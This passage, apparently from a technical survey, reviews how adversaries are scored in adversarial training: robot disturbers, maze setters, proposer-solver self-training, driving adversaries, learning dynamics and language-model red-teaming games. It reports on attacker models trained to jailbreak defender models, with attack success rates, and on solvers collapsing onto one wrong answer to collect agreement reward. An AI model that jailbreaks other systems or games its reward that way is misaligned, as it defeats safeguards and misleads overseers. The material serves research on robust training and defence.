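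| MAGIC | No, because the attacker has a format term | Harmless replies, correct refusals and answers | The negative of the defender's score, plus format | Refusing everything; loss of general ability from imposing a format on the defender |
| SSP | Rewards add up to 1, which is equivalent | A low harm rating | A high harm rating | Both sides' scores rising together |
| AdvGame | No | Deflecting harmful requests, complying with harmless ones | Compliance on harmful seeds, deflection on harmless ones, only if the request is faithful | Attacks that win by causing gibberish; unreliable scalar scores |
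| AdvGRPO | No, although the two sides' scores for harm are opposed | Low harm on harmful goals, helpfulness on harmless requests | High harm, plus faithful and coherent prompts | Refusing everything; evading the judge; one score drowning out another |
| GPT-Red | Typically no, but often symmetric when a program checks a rule | Resisting the attack and finishing its task | Reaching its goal with a valid attack | Agents that resist by abandoning their work; attacks that no real outsider could carry out |

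## Scoring adversaries that disturb robots, traffic or training tasks

An adversary can also act on the learner's surroundings. It can push a simulated robot, drive the other cars on a road, or build the maze the learner must cross. Under zero-sum scoring, it can often win by making the task impossible, much like the attackers that win by causing gibberish.

The designer can respond by limiting what the adversary can do or by changing its reward. Limiting the adversary keeps the game zero-sum, and the equilibrium guarantee then covers every disturbance within the limit. Changing the reward usually makes the game general-sum.

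### Pushing a simulated robot

Robots usually train in simulation, which never quite matches the real world. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats such mismatches as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. A robot that withstands such forces should therefore cope with a wrong friction value.

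"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" describes an adversary trained to push on chosen points of a robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. At every step the robot receives a reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. The two networks take turns learning, with one fixed while the other trains. The adversary found attacks that make physical sense. When a cart balancing a pole is moving fast, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, and the pole falls unless the cart speeds up even more. A push the other way would do less harm, since the cart could slow down.

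Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without it on each of five simulated tasks, and compared the best policy from each group with no adversary present. Training with the adversary raised the score from 5,093 to 5,444 on a running robot called HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on a two-legged walker. It made little or no difference on the other three tasks. The policies trained with the adversary also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction. These results support using an adversary, but they don't show whether zero-sum scoring is better than other ways to score the adversary, because all the comparisons are with ordinary reinforcement learning.

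The designer has to set a limit on how hard the adversary can push. With a limit of zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, training concentrates on the robot's worst episodes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

If an adversary is so strong that the robot falls whatever it does, every action has the same return, so the average policy-gradient update is zero and the robot learns nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw this happen with a simulated hopper in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They raised the adversary's strength from 0.1 to 1.0 times the hopper's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the zero-sum adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero, where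 it stayed.

A robot can still learn against an adversary just below that strength, but it may learn the wrong behavior. If it is shoved at every step in training, slow, careful steps work best, and it will keep taking them when nobody is pushing it.

Researchers still use the zero-sum version, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from this game. Much of the later work keeps the adversary but changes its limits or reward.

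### Charging the adversary for its pushes

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, point out that an adversary paid only for the robot's cost can keep gaining by pushing harder. They score both players on a ratio instead:

$$J = \frac{\text{robot's accumulated cost}}{\text{accumulated squared size of the pushes}}$$

The robot tries to lower $J$, the cost divided by the square of the push size, and the adversary tries to raise it. Suppose a push of size 1 causes a cost of 10 and a push of size 2 causes a cost of 30. An adversary rewarded for cost alone prefers the larger push. Under the ratio, the smaller push scores 10/1 = 10 and the larger one scores 30/4 = 7.5, so the adversary prefers the smaller one. The game is still zero-sum in the ratio, but not in the robot's cost. In training, the robot's update has the same direction as it would if only cost counted, and the ratio takes effect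 by changing how the adversary behaves.

Lee and Lee tested the method on two pendulum-balancing tasks. On the harder one, a double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of all the methods at every force level, including a force larger than any in training. It also had the lowest cost in 8 of 9 combinations of changed masses. Its advantage was smaller on the single pendulum.

The ratio grows without bound as the pushes shrink towards zero, because the cost of balancing stays above zero even when nobody pushes. An adversary that fully maximised the ratio would therefore barely push at all. Lee and Lee also acknowledge that the ratio gives no formal robustness guarantee.

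In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) train an adversary to disturb a humanoid robot's sensor readings and motor commands within fixed bounds. The adversary earns reward when the robot falls or becomes unstable, and receives a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every step on which it attacks. The paper calls the game "non-zero-sum". The penalty teaches the adversary to save its attacks for critical moments. In one example, it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot was about to climb stairs.

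The researchers compared this adversary with one that attacked at every step. In simulation without disturbances, robots trained against the constant attacker did worse than robots trained on random disturbances, because the constant attacks had made them over-cautious. Robots trained against the selective attacker lost less performance as the permitted attacks grew stronger. The robot's performance improved as the attack penalty $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 and declined as it rose further to 10, because the adversary then attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much.

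Zhang and colleagues also tested walking on a real robot, with 20 attempts on each type of terrain:

| Terrain | Trained on random disturbances | Trained against the selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The gains on hardware are large, but they are measured against random disturbances. The constant attacker appears only in the simulated tests and, unlike the selective attacker, has no fee, so the results show the value of the fee rather than of general-sum scoring in general.

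### Adversaries that build the training tasks

An adversary can also choose the task itself. Dennis and colleagues trained a setter that builds mazes on a grid by placing the learner, the goal and then the obstacles one by one. The learner sees only the part of the maze near it. A zero-sum setter does best by walling off the goal. Learners trained this way ended up solving mazes no more complex than those solved by learners trained on random mazes.

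Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The setter earns the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{gap} = \text{second agent's score} - \text{learner's score}$$

Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Zero-sum setter earns | PAIRED setter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
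| Only the second agent solves it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both solve it | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The zero-sum setter gets the same reward for an impossible maze as for a hard but solvable one that the learner fails. The impossible maze is also safer for the setter, because the learner can never learn to solve it. The PAIRED setter gets no reward for an impossible maze and the full reward for a maze that only the second agent can solve.

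Once the learner masters that maze, the gap falls to zero and the setter has to find a harder one. If agents also score more for finishing quickly, the setter is rewarded for raising the difficulty gradually. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, and the second agent scores 0.9 on the shorter one and 0.6 on the longer one. The gap is larger on the shorter maze, so the setter picks the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve.

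PAIRED replaces the zero-sum game over the learner's score with one over the gap between a second agent's score and the learner's. The setter, which designs the mazes, and the second agent both receive this gap as their reward, and the learner receives its negative. The learner can't affect the second agent's score on a given maze, so its best response is still to score as highly as it can.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes. PAIRED learners did clearly better than the others but still failed most of the time. They solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for learners trained with a zero-sum setter and 0% for those trained on random mazes. On a harder maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

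### When the gap misleads

The gap is a stand-in for regret, the difference between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score. Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner minimises its worst-case regret if the players reach a Nash equilibrium and the setter and the second agent jointly choose their policies as a best response to the learner. For cases where the setter and the second agent don't coordinate, they proved only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the second agent is weak. A solvable maze that neither agent solves has a gap of zero, so the setter gets no reward for building it.

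Luck can also create a gap. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let both agents attempt each maze several times, then subtract the learner's average score from the second agent's best score. Suppose a task's score is 0 or 1, depending on a coin flip that neither agent can influence, and each agent gets four attempts. The second agent's best score averages about 0.94 and the learner's score averages 0.5, so the setter earns about 0.44 on average for a task from which the learner can learn nothing.

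Even the true regret can favour a bad policy when successes differ a lot in value. Suppose the learner faces one of two tasks without knowing which. A careful policy succeeds in both and scores 1 each time. A bold policy scores 10 in the first task but fails the second and scores 0. No other policy does better in either task. The careful policy's worst regret is 9, because it scores 1 in the first task when 10 was possible. The bold policy's worst regret is only 1, so minimising the worst regret selects it even though it fails a task that the careful policy solves. Dennis and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the scores of any two successes differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and that the same holds for any two failures.

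### Scores between zero-sum and regret

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, put zero-sum scoring and regret on one scale. Their adversary maximises

$$\alpha \,(-R) + (1-\alpha)\, V^*$$

where $R$ is the learner's return and $V^*$ is the highest return possible in the environment that the adversary has created. They estimate $V^*$ by training a third agent, called the oracle. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives zero-sum scoring, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives half the regret.

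Under this formula, the adversary's incentive changes at $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose the learner does as well as possible in an environment, so that $R = V^* = x$. The adversary then earns $(1 - 2\alpha)\,x$. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the adversary earns more when $x$ is low, so it gains by making the environment so hard that no learner could do well. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, it gains by making the environment easier. At 0.5, it earns nothing whatever the value of $x$, so it can gain only from environments in which the learner could do better.

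Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated moon lander whose commands took effect after a delay chosen by the adversary. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.5, the lander handled different delays well. With 0.6 or 1.0 it became over-cautious, and with 0 it was not robust. These runs changed only $\alpha$, so they are more direct evidence about scoring than most of the results above, although they come from one simple task.

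Their method also treats training as a Stackelberg game in which the learner commits first. Von Neumann's theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter in small zero-sum games, but Huang and colleagues note that it can matter when the players are neural networks, whose objectives have a more complicated shape. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, an update that accounted for the adversary's response was more stable than two standard methods that didn't.

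*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) also reports that a Stackelberg version of its method trains more steadily and performs better under light disturbances. Garrido-Merchán explains that a designer may be choosing between a Stackelberg game and a simultaneous one without realising it. Training the adversary to convergence before each learner update produces the first, while updating both at the same rate produces the second.

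### Proposers and solvers

In language-model training, the counterpart of the setter is a proposer that writes problems for a solver to answer. Both learn from the results, without any human-written tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied when this kind of training works. They used one four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, in both roles. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict what the program would print. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. If the solver earns 1 for each correct answer, the two average rewards sum to 1, which is equivalent to zero-sum scoring.

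The counterpart of a walled-off maze is a program with no fixed answer, such as one that prints items in an order that changes from run to run. Pu and colleagues kept such programs out of training by admitting a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

They also varied the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers, measured as the share of 16 answers that match. The proposer's reward depended on a pass rate, which they measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The model's accuracy before training was about 0.14.

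| Proposer's reward is based on | Solver earns reward for | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correct answers | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |
| Claimed output | Correct answers | Not tested | 0.006 |

Every version learned with the gate, including those in which the solver never saw a correct answer, and every version collapsed without it. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 steps they had nearly full reward and almost no correct answers. Solvers rewarded for correct answers collapsed because the training pool had filled with programs with no fixed answer.

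In one case, using real outputs to score the proposer sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for a solver rewarded for agreement to settle on a shared answer.

They repeated the experiment in a small arithmetic language in which every valid program has exactly one answer. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed, with accuracy falling from about 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18. Solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near the starting level, at 0.50 and 0.58. The gate is therefore less important when tasks can't be ambiguous and the solver's reward depends on correctness.

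A leaky gate did damage that was easy to overlook. Using the version with agreement rewards and claimed outputs, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed:

- At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668.
- At 20%, test accuracy was still 0.651.
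- At 40%, it was 0.004. A broader test that mixed in other kinds of problem still showed 0.329, slightly above its starting level of 0.313.

Opening the gate later in training didn't help. A run that kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% had an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept it strict throughout.

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training pool matters more than how the designer scores it. Their experiments support this for the rewards they tried, but every version rewarded the proposer for the solver's failures. They didn't test a proposer rewarded for a performance gap, as in PAIRED. Under their scoring, the proposer still gets the full reward for a program with a fixed answer that is far too hard to predict. Even with a strict gate, progress eventually stalled, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's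 programs qualified for the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that problems match the solver's level.

### Other drivers on the road

Developers of self-driving cars want to train them on dangerous situations, which are rare in recorded traffic. An adversary that controls other vehicles can create these situations, but if it is rewarded only for crashes, it can drive straight into the learner's car. Few real drivers do this, and the learner may have no way to avoid the crash.

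In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the learner had to merge onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. Within about 20 rounds of training, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane before the learner could enter it. The learner picked up no useful behavior and ran into the end of the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner merged and then immediately moved to the far lane, away from the other car. The two versions used different training algorithms, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

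A realism term reduces the adversary's reward for driving in ways that real people rarely do. Suppose that swerving across the road causes a crash 95% of the time and a late cut-in causes one 30% of the time. An adversary that earns 1 per crash and nothing otherwise chooses the swerve. If the realism term subtracts 1 for the swerve and 0.1 for the cut-in, the adversary earns an average of −0.05 for the swerve and 0.20 for the cut-in, so it chooses the cut-in. The learner then practises against something it is likely to meet. The game is now general-sum, since the learner doesn't gain what the adversary loses through the penalty. However, the designer has to decide what counts as plausible, and the learner gets less practice with anything outside that range.

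*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds its adversary from a world model, a network trained on driving logs to predict how the vehicles around a car will move. The researchers label one or two vehicles in a scene as attackers and train the network to drive them so that the planner, the program that steers the learner's car, scores worse. The other vehicles drive normally. Part of each attacker's reward is the difference between the planner's score when that vehicle drives normally and when it attacks. This part of the reward is small if the planner would have scored badly without the attack.

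Nie and colleagues describe the problem as a constrained zero-sum game, but the training objectives are general-sum because each side has penalties that don't count as gains for the other. The adversary's objective includes a penalty for drifting from the original traffic model. The planner's includes separate penalties for drifting from its earlier driving and for doing worse in normal traffic.

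The adversary first learns against the original planner, and the planner then learns against the frozen adversary. In the second stage, the researchers measure how much worse the planner does than the original planner under the same attack, which is again a kind of regret, and give the most weight to the attacks with the largest shortfall.

The trained planner outscored the original, Plan-R1, in simulated driving on two public benchmarks, nuPlan and InterPlan. On hard nuPlan scenes in which other cars replay recorded movements, the score rose from 77.45 to 80.05. On a version of InterPlan built from rare situations, it rose from 34.89 to 40.70. Scores on ordinary scenes changed little, from 91.23 to 91.24 with replayed traffic and from 90.04 to 90.71 with traffic that reacted to the car.

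The attacks also worked against other planners. Across seven planners, including the newly trained one, replacing the normal simulated traffic with the adversary lowered the average score from 70.24 to 67.46. As one would expect from awkward but plausible traffic, most of the loss came from slower progress and closer calls, while the planners stayed on the road and within the speed limit about as often as before.

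When Nie and colleagues removed the planner's own penalties that protect normal driving, the score on the hard scenes rose only from 80.05 to 80.20. But the score on ordinary scenes with reactive traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below the original planner's 90.04.

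## Training against an opponent that also learns

Nie and colleagues trained their driving adversary and their planner one after the other, so each learned against a fixed opponent. When both sides learn together, an update that improves the defender against the attacker's current policy may be useless against its next one, and the two can keep adapting to each other without getting any closer to an equilibrium. Several methods prevent this in zero-sum games, but their guarantees mostly don't hold in general-sum games, and one theorem rules out a class of replacements.

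### Why two learners can go in circles

At the equilibrium of the guard game against the saboteur, the defender guards A 80% of the time and the saboteur strikes A 20% of the time. Suppose the defender instead guards A with probability $0.8 + x$ and the saboteur strikes it with probability $0.2 + y$. Multiplying out the payoffs gives the defender an expected loss of $0.8 - 5xy$. Apart from the constants, the two sides are fighting over

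$$f(x, y) = xy$$

which the defender tries to raise by choosing $x$ and the saboteur tries to lower by choosing $y$. If the saboteur strikes A too often, $y$ is positive and the defender does better by raising $x$. Once $x$ is positive, the saboteur does better by lowering $y$. When $y$ drops below zero, the defender starts to lower $x$ again. Each adjustment is a sensible response, but together they carry the pair around the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$.

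Suppose both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t$$

Squaring and adding the two equations gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,\big(x_t^2 + y_t^2\big)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ at every step. After 100 steps the pair has circled the equilibrium a little more than one and a half times and is 1.64 times its starting distance away. A smaller step $\eta$ only slows the growth, because the factor $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ is always above 1. In the guard game itself, the circles would grow until a probability hit 0 or 1.

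### What averaging achieves

Although the current policies circle, their average can still approach the equilibrium. The condition is that both sides learn without regret. Over $T$ rounds, the defender's regret against its best single action is

$$R_T = \max_{d'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_D(d', a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_D(d_t, a_t)$$

The defender learns without regret if $R_T/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the attacker does. Simple algorithms achieve this when payoffs are bounded. Multiplicative weights, for example, keeps a weight for each action and adjusts it after every round according to how well that action would have done.

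Suppose both sides have an average regret of at most $\epsilon$. Let $\bar u$ be the defender's average payoff, and let $\bar d$ and $\bar a$ be the frequencies with which the two sides played their actions. In a zero-sum game,

$$\max_{d} u_D(d, \bar a) \le \bar u + \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{a} u_D(\bar d, a) \ge \bar u - \epsilon$$

The left inequality restates the defender's regret, and the right one restates the attacker's, with the sign flipped because the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. The two bounds are $2\epsilon$ apart, so neither side can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching away from its average policy. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the pair of average policies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

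In the $xy$ game, starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ with a fixed step of 0.1, the average of the first 100 positions is only 0.26 from the equilibrium, although the players are by then 1.64 away. Because the circles keep growing, the average would eventually move away from the equilibrium too. The guarantees therefore assume that the steps shrink over time or that the designer sets them small enough for the planned length of training.

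Averaging policies is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, and keeping hundreds of old copies to choose among at random takes a lot of memory. Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP* that deep reinforcement learning keeps the last network, so the last policy is the one that needs to converge.

### What changes when the attacker has its own objective

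The right-hand inequality above holds only if the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. If the attacker has its own objective, its low regret limits how much more it could have earned but gives no lower bound on the defender's payoff. Joint play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the defender's action frequencies may not be part of any Nash equilibrium, as can happen in the game of chicken.

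The zero-sum guarantee also extends to strategically zero-sum games. Regret compares actions against the same opponent play, so any term that depends only on the opponent's move cancels out, and multiplying the payoffs only rescales the regret. The average strategies of two no-regret learners therefore still approach a Nash equilibrium in the thief's version of the guard game. The same is true in a zero-sum contest where the attacker earns a format bonus.

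In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no learning rule in a broad class converges to a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game, even if only games with exactly one equilibrium are considered. A rule is uncoupled if the way each player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Independent reinforcement learners are uncoupled, since the attacker's updates use only the attacker's reward. The theorem covers uncoupled rules that adjust the players' mixed strategies smoothly in continuous time, without randomness, using only the current strategies and each player's own payoffs.

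The theorem doesn't rule out success in particular games. It also doesn't cover rules that use the opponent's payoffs, or rules that experiment at random and remember earlier play, some of which find equilibria. In zero-sum games, uncoupledness is no restriction, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

### Making the last policy converge

Several changes to the update rule affect where the current policies end up. The $xy$ game is simple enough to work out the effect of each change, starting at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium.

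| Update rule, with steps of 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Both sides update at once | 1.64 after 100 steps and growing |
| The sides take turns, each responding to the other's latest move | Stays between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both update at once with optimistic steps | 0.61 after 100 steps and shrinking |
| Both update at once, then move 2% of the way back to the starting point | Settles at 0.20 |
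| The same, but the current position becomes the new reference point each time play settles | 0.20, then 0.04, then 0.008 |

When the attacker and defender take turns updating, their strategies still cycle, but the cycles stop growing. An optimistic learner doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which in effect predicts that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. A defender that learns this way starts to turn back before the attacker has fully reacted, so the cycles shrink.

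The methods in the last two rows pull each side towards a reference policy. A pull of 2% multiplies the distance from the settling point by about $0.98 \times 1.005 \approx 0.985$ per step, so play spirals inwards. If the reference is fixed, play settles on a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent works this way, so a designer who uses it has to weaken the pull gradually to reach the true equilibrium.

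R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, replaces the reference with a snapshot of the current policy every $K$ steps. In the $xy$ game, each replacement cuts the remaining distance from the equilibrium to a fifth if play has had time to settle. The pull toward the reference doesn't need to be weakened, because it vanishes at the equilibrium, where the snapshot and the current policy are the same.

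Savcı uses the running average of the player's own past policies as the reference. The average changes a little at every step, whereas a snapshot stays fixed and then changes abruptly. Savcı proves that the last policy converges if play starts close enough to an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, and conjectures that it also converges from further away if the pull toward the average is weak. In larger games, a strong pull sometimes drew the current policy and the average together at a point that was not an equilibrium, and both then stopped changing.

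Any moving reference can also become stale. A snapshot held for 200 steps lags the current policy by 100 steps on average and 200 at most, while a running average can lag by a steady 100. In experiments with neural networks, the worst lag predicted when the pull toward the reference would drag a policy back into an exploitable state. With these settings, R-NaD failed in 10 of 40 runs and the running average in none. Across all settings, the two failed about equally often, and a designer could have prevented R-NaD's failures by halving the interval between snapshots. Savcı's evidence therefore supports the running average more as a default setting than as a better method. The advantage also appeared only where plain training cycles.

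Another remedy is to let the two sides learn at different speeds. Suppose the attacker in the $xy$ game has a penalty of $y^2/2$ and adapts fully before each defender step. Its best response is always $y = -x$, so the defender faces a fixed problem. The defender's update becomes $x \leftarrow x - 0.1x$, which moves it straight toward the equilibrium without circling.

Formenti and colleagues build on this idea in SMIDA, their algorithm for a game between two language models that answer the same prompt. The leader learns more slowly than the follower, and a penalty pulls each towards a reference policy. They prove that the latest policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalties included, and that the error falls by at least a fixed proportion per step. The proof covers a zero-sum game in which the algorithm can store a probability for every possible answer. It does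 not cover the version for neural networks, which uses the same method.

Savcı's theorem is also about zero-sum payoff tables. Most language-model trainers nevertheless already apply a pull through the drift penalties described earlier. These penalties pull toward the model as it was before training, so they act like a fixed reference, which steadies learning but changes where it ends.

### Frozen, alternating and simultaneous opponents

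A designer also chooses when each side may learn. The simplest schedule freezes one side while the other learns to approximate a best response. This suits testing, as in Littman's soccer experiment, but is less useful for producing a defender. Liu and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of requests and another by joint play, both with example answers mixed in. The defender trained on fixed requests quickly reached near-perfect scores in training, but it gave harmful answers to 50.5% of adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, compared with 37.2% for the jointly trained model and 74.2% before training. Without the example answers, joint training took 44–48% longer on two smaller models.

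An attacker trained against a frozen defender also specializes in beating that defender. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone did better mainly against the defender they had trained on and worse against others. Formenti and colleagues argue that, in their game, a follower facing a fixed leader could likewise learn weaknesses specific to that leader.

With alternating updates, each side trains for a while against a frozen copy of the other. AdvGRPO switches which side it trains every ten steps. When Bullwinkel and colleagues switched after every step instead, the average attack success rate rose from 22.9% to 28.2% on a collection of public jailbreak prompts and from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench. The three runs behind each average differed by about as much as these increases, so the advantage of longer turns is uncertain.

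The starting point seems to matter more. If both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then almost never succeeds, and neither side has much to learn from. Starting AdvGRPO without a trained attacker raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, although the standard deviation across the three runs was 16.9 points.

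Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red use simultaneous updates, which change both the attacker and the defender after every batch of games. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist an attack, then recovered when the attacker found another.

A success rate that goes up and down could also mean the two sides are circling. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested saved copies of the attacker from different stages of training against saved copies of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender. If the two sides had been circling, later attackers would have done worse against some of the old defenders. The defender's robustness to attacks outside the training set also rose fairly steadily, and it ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers.

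### Training against a population

A learner can train against many opponents instead of only the latest one. The oldest version of this is fictitious play, in which each side best-responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. In the guard game, the defender guards A whenever the saboteur has struck it in more than a fifth of past rounds, and the saboteur strikes A whenever the defender has guarded it in less than four-fifths of them. Neither side randomises, but the defender's frequency of guarding A approaches 80% and the saboteur's frequency of striking it approaches 20%. Under fictitious play, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In 1964, Shapley found a general-sum game with three actions per player in which they never settle.

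Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, applies the idea to neural networks. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It repeats these steps:

1. Play every attacker in the collection against every defender and record the average scores in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives a mixture over the attackers and a mixture over the defenders.
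3. Train a new attacker against the defender mixture and a new defender against the attacker mixture.
4. Add both to the collection.

When neither new policy improves on the current mixtures, those mixtures are an equilibrium. Step 2 is a linear program when scores are zero-sum, but with general-sum scores the designer may have to choose among several equilibria in every round.

Ma and colleagues use this approach in their Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS) for conversations between an attacking and a defending language model. They keep a population of attackers, each meant to represent a human expert with a different background. The solver looks for the best mixture using Nash solvers and fictitious play, and also scores how varied the attacks are. Ma and colleagues argue that the game needs a population because its strategies form a "spinning top". At middling skill levels, many strategies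 beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a learner that trains against only one of them learns to beat only that one.

### Does a learning defender keep the attacks varied?

Many designers expect joint training to prevent mode collapse, because a defender that learns should take the attacker's favourite attack away.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Liu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. They also report the effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to the rarely used ones. The base model found the jointly trained attacker's messages much more surprising, with a perplexity of 24.74 compared with 8.62 for an attacker trained alone. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text.)

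In the same experiments, a learning defender was not enough by itself to make attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that precedes each player's message, joint training produced the least varied attacks of all, less varied even than those of the attacker that faced a frozen defender.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested the claim by running the same training with a learning defender and with a frozen one. In each of 24 iterations, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. An attack earned a reward of 1 if the judge ruled it successful and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforced the successes within each group of 16. The learning defender trained after every second attacker update.

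Tava measured the variety of attacks with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The score is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by that average before training. A score of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

| Study and measure | Frozen defender | Learning defender |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: share of attacks using the commonest tactic | 86.3% | Under 30% |
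| Liu and colleagues: effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Tava: variety kept after 12 iterations | 0.496 | 0.891 |
| Tava: variety kept after 24 iterations | 0.519 | 0.552 |

The learning defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacks by about six iterations but did not prevent it. Halfway through, its run seemed to have kept more variety, but by the end the two runs were almost equally varied. More than 80% of the attacks in each run's last few iterations began with the same four words.

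Tava made only one run of each kind, and the two runs already differed by 0.16 after two iterations, before the defender in the joint run could have had any effect. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) makes the comparison a little firmer with three more runs of the same joint set-up, which ended with scores of 0.61 to 0.63. These runs confirm that joint training narrows attacks, but the study had no frozen defender, so it doesn't show whether one would have been worse. At iteration 12, the three runs scored 0.70 to 0.76, well above the frozen run's 0.496, which supports the idea of a delay.

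The attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final scores of the three runs to between 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains part of the narrowing. One of seven broad categories of attack also grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw the attacker in AdvGRPO settle on a few ways of presenting its requests, even though the defender was learning too. They suspect this is why their defender remained weak against other kinds of jailbreaks.

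### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is probably how much the defenders learned. Self-RedTeam's defender came to answer almost every attack harmlessly, so an attacker that kept to one tactic would have earned less and less. In Tava's joint run, each defender update took only about 12 optimiser steps. Over the last four iterations, 57–65% of the attacks still worked, about the same as the 51–67% against the frozen defender. The attacker could keep repeating itself because the defender never learned to resist its attacks. This defender was far from a no-regret learner, since a fixed policy of refusing those attacks would have done much better. Tava accepts that training the defender more might change the result.

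The attackers' tasks also differed. Liu and colleagues' attacker had up to 13,000 seed requests to rewrite, both harmful and harmless. Tava's attacker worked on the same 96 harmful requests in every iteration and earned reward only for success. Tava found that attacks similar to earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, with or without a learning defender. Rewarding only success reinforces these attacks, so the next batch contains more of them and is less varied. Tava thinks the narrowing begins with this reinforcement but never varied the reward to test it.

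The two measures also differ. Liu and colleagues counted tactics across many different seeds, while Tava compared several attacks on one request. An attacker that used one tactic for each kind of request would look varied by the first measure but repetitive by the second. This difference explains little of the disagreement, however, because Tava's attacker also became more repetitive across requests.

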